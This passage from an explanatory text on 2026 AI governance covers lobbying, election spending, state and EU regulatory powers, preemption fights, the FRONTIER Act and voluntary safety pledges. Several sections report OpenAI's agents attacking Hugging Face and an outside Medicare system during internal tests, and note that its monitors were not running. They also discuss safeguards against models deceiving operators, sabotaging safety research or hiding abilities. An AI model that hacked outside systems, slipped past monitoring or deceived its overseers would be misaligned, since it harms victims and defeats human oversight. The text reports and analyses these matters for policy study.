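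Sacks also has financial interests, as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering policy to the industry's benefit. Investors in startups tend to gain from light rules, and a leading laboratory can gain from heavy ones. Whoever makes the argument about fixed costs, it has to be judged by the thresholds in an actual bill.

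### Tracing influence on a rule

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture US regulation. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, came up most often, in 15 interviews. It was followed by direct advocacy such as lobbying (13), influence over academic research (10), control of information (9), and the media and officials' deference to prestigious companies (7 each). Most experts worried that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals over others, whereas Sacks worries about heavy rules.

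Seventeen interviews can show which mechanisms informed people consider important, but not how often each one works. They are still a useful warning to anyone who tracks only lobbying and campaign money, which companies have to disclose, because the channel the experts mentioned most leaves the fewest records.

A researcher can trace corporate influence by choosing one decision, such as a threshold or an exemption, collecting its successive drafts, and listing who gains from each change. The researcher can then look for dated contact between those companies and the people who made the change. A company's written request is especially useful because its wording can be compared with the final text. By that comparison, SB 53 gave OpenAI a small part of what its letter requested, which is consistent with modest influence but doesn't prove any, because many others were lobbying on the same bill.

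Lobbying filings are the easiest record to find. Companies report their federal lobbying every quarter, including the amount spent and the subjects raised. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These were record quarters for all three, but Meta alone spent $5.9 million, slightly more than the three combined (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly their usual amounts, while Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

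Even these simple totals can mislead. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a watchdog group, puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, while the three filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Nvidia uses a definition from tax law, which can include lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two, but that alone would not produce two totals for the same companies. The gap could also come from double counting, because a company's filing already includes what it pays to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money in their own filings. Adding up only one kind of filing avoids this.

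The filings also don't state a company's position on the subjects it lists. OpenAI listed antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, and Anthropic listed export controls and a bill about data centres' electricity costs. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a subject does not reveal whether the company supported or opposed a particular clause, and that spending does not show that it got the result it wanted. Letters, testimony and proposed amendments can show the company's position.

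Some of the most effective lobbying may barely appear in the filings. Federal law generally requires people to register as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive who telephones the president need not be named. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, though none had shipped. Visitor logs, official diaries and congressional investigations are better sources for such contact than quarterly lobbying totals.

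An account of someone's move between industry and government should also include when they moved, which job they held, which decisions they worked on, and whether they sold their investments or stayed out of matters that affected them. Sacks's case shows that knowing someone moved from industry into government is not enough to tell which policies they will favour. An official from a venture capital firm may favour startups, while one from a frontier developer may favour rules that the developer already meets. Governments also need people who understand AI, and most of those people have worked in the industry.

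Research funding is harder to trace because universities do not report it in one place. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. To judge a funded study, readers can check whether the funder could choose the question, see the results early or stop publication, and whether researchers without such funding reach the same conclusion. These checks are more informative than the grant itself, which does not make a finding false.

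Corporate influence is easier to trace in expert committees, because governments usually publish the members' names and sometimes the drafts. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, many of them from industry, to write ethical guidelines for AI. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the task of proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He later wrote that industry representatives had objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger was a party to the dispute, but anyone can compare the wording. The change is also a good example of agenda-setting, because legislators are less likely to be asked to ban a use that nobody calls forbidden.

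### The 2026 elections

Rival groups with money from the AI industry tried to influence the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours light federal rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First favours stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

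| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending per candidate backed | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim doesn't match these figures, at least for the two main AI groups. But some of Public First's money comes from people at a frontier developer, so its spending is also a form of industry influence.

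Super PACs have to name their donors, but donors can also give to related nonprofits, which often don't name theirs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections. That condition has limited value, because a gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work frees different money for campaigns. *Election results* (White), part of a public tracker of AI and cryptocurrency money, lets readers compare the results with the groups' and donors' spending.

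Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate is a poor measure of the effect of its money. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight with an even chance would expect 42 of its 48 candidates to win even if its advertisements changed no votes. Leading the Future did back many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to closely contested general elections.

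The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

Spending in favour of light rules failed just as visibly. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees, one part of Leading the Future and the other closely linked to it, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Musk's aims went well beyond AI, and a strong national swing to the Democrats helped defeat both campaigns.

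Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants tighter rules, had better results. It spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. One was Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom Leading the Future's Republican arm had supported. The same swing makes it hard to tell whether Guardrails Alliance's spending contributed to the losses. Estimating the effect of money would mean comparing similar districts with and without the advertisements, or comparing each result with polls taken before the spending began.

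Helping a candidate win office may not secure their support on AI policy either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor, who then endorsed state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. The group also lost funding after Bores was defeated, because OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million.

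Bores's defeat could still frighten other politicians away from the subject, which would not show up in any election result. But politicians currently face pressure from voters to take it up. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do more harm than good, and a former adviser to President Biden told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear those voters more than the industry's money.

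Money may be more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Supporters of a new AI law will need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat votes for it, while its opponents need only 41 senators to block it.

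## Checking what regulators can compel

An AI law can pass by a large majority and still give officials very little power. One statute may let them withdraw a model from sale, while another with a similar title entitles them to a summary every three months. Five questions help to tell such laws apart:

1. Can the authority demand information that a company would rather keep private?
2. Can it test a model before release?
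3. Can it stop a release?
4. Can it fine a company that breaks the rules?
5. Can it afford the staff to do all this?

The answers should come from the text of a law and include the date each power takes effect. Announcements often describe powers that are years away or that depend on the company's consent.

### Five authorities in December 2026

| Authority | Demand information | Test before release | Stop a release | Fine | Staff |
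|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No | If the developer agrees | No | No | A Commerce Department office that no statute establishes |
| California, under SB 53 | Specified documents and incident reports | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation | SB 53 creates no specialist unit |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Similar documents, from 1 January 2027 | No | No | From 2027, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
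| EU AI Office | Yes | Can examine models, but a release needs no approval | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | More than 125 people in 2025, for all its work |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | If the developer agrees | No | No | About £66 million a year |

The table covers formal powers only. The White House had none of them over GPT-5.6, yet OpenAI limited that model's release when officials asked.

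CAISI's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The UK institute also relies on developers' agreement. Voluntary testing can work well when a developer wants expert advice or wants to tell customers that a government has tested its model, but it works less well when the developer expects bad news. If a thorough test takes four weeks and the developer hands over the model ten days before launch, the testers can do only about a third of the work, and no law entitles them to more time.

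California can compel AI developers to disclose information, but its powers are narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. SB 53 doesn't let the office demand the test results behind a summary or delay a launch, and only the attorney general can sue for fines.

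Smaller frontier developers, with revenue of $500 million or less, must also report incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause covers only large ones. A developer with $400 million in revenue could therefore illegally hide an incident without risking an SB 53 fine.

The public sees little of what California receives. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. There are good security reasons for this, but a journalist who suspects that a company failed to report an incident cannot check.

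New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but sets shorter deadlines, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer will have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. Large, privately held developers will also have to identify everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company. New York's new office can add reporting duties by regulation, whereas California would need another law. New York's legislators agreed to much lower fines to get a law that the governor would accept. Both maximums fell by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

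The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers of the five. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and examine the models, including their source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or recall the model. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, four months ago. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers also don't need a licence under the Act, so a company can launch a model and contest the Commission's objections afterwards.

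### An incident that SB 53 did not cover

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. Much of SB 53 applies when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available for someone outside the company to use. Sharing a model mainly so that outsiders can develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. The EU's duties likewise depend mostly on a developer placing a model on the European market, so they mostly don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

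SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address internal use, and its incident rules apply whether or not the developer has released the model. But the definition of an incident is so narrow that the Hugging Face attack appears to fall outside it. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, considers the omission a mistake.

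Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also moved risk assessments of internally used models from public reports to confidential summaries. The analysis doesn't show who asked for these changes.

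The narrow definition also makes the reporting deadlines less useful than they look. After recording the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn Australia. California's deadline is 15 days and New York's is 72 hours, but neither would have applied, because nobody was hurt. Even if one had, OpenAI would have had to report to an office in Sacramento or New York, and the Australian agency would still have depended on someone to pass the report on.

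OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law by requiring monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not let the state inspect or stop a test. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and signed two bills on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California laws usually take effect the January after the governor signs them.

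Thresholds can open gaps in a law over time even if nobody amends it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods later produce an equally capable and equally dangerous one with a third as many. The new model needs about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so neither law covers it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

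Overlapping jurisdictions cause confusion too. In California, one office receives incident reports and another sues. New York splits enforcement between its attorney general and a new office, which did not yet have a name when the law firm Davis Polk described the arrangement. Overlap can also help, because an authority without an AI law may be able to use older laws. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, a group of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, which apply to companies of every kind.

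### What Europe postponed

The EU delayed a different part of the AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems. These are systems that companies and public bodies use for purposes such as hiring, lending, education and policing, or that manufacturers build into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes such as hiring, and by a year to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

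The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards were late. Without them, a small company would have had to guess what "appropriate" data quality meant, while a large one could have paid lawyers for their best guess. But the delay also postpones protection for the people these systems judge. If the mortgage applicant whose income disappeared from an AI summary lived in the EU, the duties for lending systems would not protect that person until the end of 2027.

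The delay may also help established companies. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, until their makers significantly change the design, so a longer delay lets more products qualify. A company that sells a hiring tool in 2027 can keep selling the same version in 2028 without complying, while a newcomer that launches in 2028 has to comply from the first day.

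The Omnibus delayed the rules for AI tools such as employers' CV screeners, but it left much of the Act in force. The bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models, went ahead on schedule, as did the Commission's power to enforce them. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

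### Seven and a half minutes of sales

For a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about seven and a half minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would cost the same company $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the company can earn an extra $20 million by skipping a required safety step and launching early. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to make skipping the step unprofitable. It includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would allow fines of $1 million per violation per day.

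| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance needed to outweigh a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Not enough even if certain |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | Not enough even if certain |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 60 days | $60 million | 33% |
| EU AI Act | $2.1 billion | About 1% |

Authorities rarely impose the maximum penalty, so the chance of a penalty would have to be higher to offset the gain. The maximum also depends on how a court counts violations. If it found 30 separate violations of SB 53, the maximum would rise to $30 million, and the expected penalty would match or exceed the gain if the company had at least a two-thirds chance of paying it.

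The chance of a fine depends on the other items in the checklist. An authority that cannot demand records will miss many violations, and one without technical staff may not recognise those it sees. Even a huge fine deters very little if nobody expects to pay it, so doubling the number of competent investigators could deter as much as doubling the fine.

The calculation leaves out costs that may matter more to a company than the fine. A public finding that it lied about safety could drive away customers such as hospitals and banks, and injured people could use the finding in their own lawsuits. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults when California filed its case.

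Orders to stop can be the largest cost. If a court took a product that earns a fifth of the company's revenue off the market for two weeks, the company would lose about $540 million in sales. Even a 10 per cent chance of such an order means an expected loss of $54 million, well above the $20 million gain. An order to hand over profits is a weaker deterrent, because it takes back only what the company gained, and only if the authority wins. With a 10 per cent chance of losing the $20 million, the company would still come out $18 million ahead on average.

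California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack seeks fines and both kinds of order, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Each $2,500 penalty would be 1/400 of SB 53's maximum, so the orders may well matter more.

Many companies obey safety laws without calculating whether it pays. But anyone judging whether a law would restrain a company under heavy competitive pressure should assume that someone there has made that calculation.

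### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, penalises large AI developers that do not follow their own frameworks. An early public test of the law came within weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

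OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on a measure of independent work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the framework ambiguous.

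The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, ten months after the complaint, no SB 53 case over the model had become public. Investigators may have quietly decided that OpenAI was right, so the silence does not show that the state ignored the complaint, but it does not clear OpenAI either. Other companies have learned nothing about how the state reads the law, and the public cannot tell whether anyone examined the evidence.

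The dispute also shows that SB 53 gives large developers an incentive to write vague frameworks. Each developer writes its own, and the law lists the subjects it must cover without setting minimum safeguards. A prosecutor can more easily check a promise of "safeguard X before any release rated high" than a promise of "appropriate safeguards", whose meaning the company's lawyers can dispute. SB 53 protects statements about compliance that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this defence does not cover a failure to follow the framework. A court might therefore accept that OpenAI honestly misread its own document and still fine it.

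In September the same group told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that OpenAI had also failed to publish the risk assessments it had committed to for the Astra models, including for loss of control. This second complaint should be easier to resolve, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments no later than the model's release. An official can look for the document and compare it with what the developer promised in its framework, without having to measure a model's autonomy.

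California sued OpenAI in November under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which offered remedies that SB 53 does not. The Hugging Face attack also probably did not meet SB 53's definition of an incident. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If so, investigators may have lost one of their best sources of information about possible violations.

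### Attempts to override state law

The federal government has been trying to displace state AI laws since before SB 53 passed. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws directly, and a federal agency can do so if Congress has authorized it. A president's order to officials does not cancel a state law by itself.

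Congress was the first to try to block state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Senators agreed less than that vote suggests. Many wanted some kind of federal standard, and the moratorium they rejected would have blocked state laws without putting any federal rules in place.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Butler (2025) argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the president could not abolish state laws this way and that the order was an admission that Congress would not act. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group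 that has opposed each of these efforts.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own outline, which proposed that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers when someone else uses their product unlawfully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*. States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws and their control over where data centres go.

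Colorado changed its law before a court had ruled on any of this. Its 2024 AI Act tried to prevent discrimination by systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure was probably not the only reason for the change, since Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law and legislators had already postponed it. But a state may weaken a law because it fears an expensive lawsuit, even one it would have won.

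The FTC joined the administration's campaign on 1 July 2026, when its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption is a real legal doctrine, but a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree. Readers can therefore check a claim that a state AI law "has been preempted" by looking for an Act of Congress, a binding regulation or a court ruling. By December 2026 the campaign had produced no such Act.

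### What the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would change

The most serious attempt at a federal law was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft published on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to let licensed auditors examine their records and systems every six months. The draft would also have put CAISI into law, with $300 million over three years. LawAI, a legal research group, describes CAISI's planned role as "quasi-regulatory".

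The two sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government much better answers to the five questions. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would need an annual independent audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed organisation that could see their unredacted records at any time. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional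 order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately would be a crime.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also closes the gap that Wiener regrets. It counts loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident whether or not anyone is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. But the power to stop a model would probably not have helped in July. It requires a present or impending catastrophic risk, which officials would have struggled to prove before OpenAI restarted its tests.

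Its thresholds improve on California's in one respect. A "large" developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. That would catch a company that had raised billions from investors but sold relatively little, which California's $500 million revenue test misses. A company with no sales would still escape the audits. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This makes sense if harmless models keep getting larger, but it is a mistake if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

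Developers choose and pay their auditors, which is a familiar threat to independence. The bill would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but an auditor could still be reluctant to lose a client's fees, especially when only a few companies in the country are large enough to need its services. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether the licensed organisations were independent.

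In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. General laws would still apply, so California could still bring a case like its November lawsuit. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and seek federal fines. California would arguably have benefited, since it would have lost its own $1 million penalty but gained the right to seek $1 million a day.

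On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed to replace this ban with a "floor", so that the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to Politico's reporting, summarised by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan might go ahead without him. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce any version.

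### One national standard or many state experiments

The best case for a single federal standard holds even if a patchwork of state laws costs little. A frontier model can cause harm in every state at once, and only the federal government can combine secret intelligence, national testing facilities and the power to stop a model everywhere. California's legislature answers only to Californians, but its rules affect developers that serve the whole country. A company may also get a faster response by reporting every incident to one competent office than by filing similar reports with several weak ones.

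The industry's main estimate is a poor guide to the benefits of preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If preemption sped up adoption by only half as much as the group assumes, the saving would fall to roughly $320 billion, and if it had no effect on adoption, to about $39 billion. The estimate also does not subtract the cost of any incident that a state law might have prevented.

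Butler makes the traditional case for states as laboratories, where a policy can start small and improve before the whole country adopts it. The frontier laws fit this description fairly well. New York copied California's definitions and shortened its reporting deadline, and the federal bill reused much of the same text. The Hugging Face attack exposed a fault in California's definition of an incident that the federal bill would avoid. Having several enforcers also makes it harder for an industry to capture oversight by winning over one agency.

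California's first anonymised incident report is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028, and neither state has brought a public case under its frontier AI law. If Congress preempted those laws now, it would have almost no evidence of whether they work. Waiting is also risky, because no state law gives anyone the power to stop a dangerous model before it causes harm.

Opponents of the June draft warned that it would replace a floor set by the states with a federal ceiling (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Trahan's floor answers this objection, but it removes much of what the industry wanted from the deal. It also leaves courts to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one, which can be hard. Suppose federal law gave developers seven days to report an incident and allowed fines of $1 million a day, while a state required a report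 within three days but capped its fine at $1 million in total. A judge who compared deadlines would keep the state law, one who compared fines would strike it down, and one who compared each provision separately might keep the deadline and discard the fine.

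## Judging voluntary safety commitments

While Congress argues over what the law should require, frontier developers work largely under promises they have made themselves. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no authority can enforce as such. Some of these promises have delayed products, and others have changed nothing that an outsider could detect. Six questions help to sort them:

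1. Who wrote the pledge?
2. What exactly does it promise, and by when?
3. Who checks whether the company has kept it?
4. Who chooses and pays the checker?
5. Who sees the result?
6. What happens if the company breaks it?

A company can mean every word of a pledge that does badly here. The questions test whether anybody else can rely on it.

### From principles to scorecards

In June 2018, after employees protested against its work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The following March it appointed eight outsiders to a council to advise it on such questions. One of them was Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Thousands of employees objected to her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigration.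 Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

Google chose the council's members and wanted only their advice, so they could not have stopped a product. The dispute was about James, but a less controversial council would have had the same weakness.

That spring the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had lost the argument over "red lines" in the EU's guidelines, accused the industry of "ethics washing", by which he meant organising ethical debates to look responsible and delay binding laws. The charge fits Google's council better than its principles. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with those principles. But Google could also rewrite them whenever it liked, without outside approval, and in February 2025 it deleted the promises on weapons and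 surveillance. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

The Biden White House tried to get more specific promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, accepted eight commitments. They agreed, among other things, to have outsiders test new models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Nine more companies signed later.

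Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into specific criteria and searched the 16 companies' public disclosures for evidence that they had met each one. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

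Like the transparency index, these scores measure disclosure more than conduct, so a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. This is a reasonable way to score, because the public gains little from a promise that only the company can check. But OpenAI ranked first, and its agents still attacked Hugging Face the following summer.

Some of the eight commitments were also much easier to keep than others. A company that promises to prioritise research on AI's risks to society can cite almost any paper as evidence that it did, but if it promises outside testing before each release and doesn't arrange it, it has clearly broken the commitment.

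### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would "police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

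It is not clear who drafted the accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, described it as a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry", which suggests that the companies had a large part in drafting it. The core of the accord is four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full.

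| Layer | What each company promises | Who checks | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | The internal team and the outside auditor | The company for its own team, unstated for the auditor | The board committee |
| Internal team | To confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | The outside auditor, in part | Unstated | The board committee |
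| Outside auditor | To "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator | Nobody | – | – |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the other layers | Nobody | – | – |

The promise that models will not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways" is the most useful line in the accord, because a victim can show that a company has broken it. It is much harder to dispute whether a company's controls are "robust", since the accord does not define the word. The accord also sets no deadline for any of its layers.

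An internal team could do some good. OpenAI has systems that monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it has acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations" involved in the Hugging Face attack, as Not For Private Gain noted. A team responsible for checking that the monitors were running might have noticed that they were not.

The outside audit is the weakest part of the accord. According to NDTV Profit (2026), the accord does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common testing method. One company's auditor could spend six months in its logs while another's read its policies in an afternoon, and both companies would have met their commitments. Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies assessing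 only their own work. But if rivals did audit one another, each would know that a harsh report might bring one in return.

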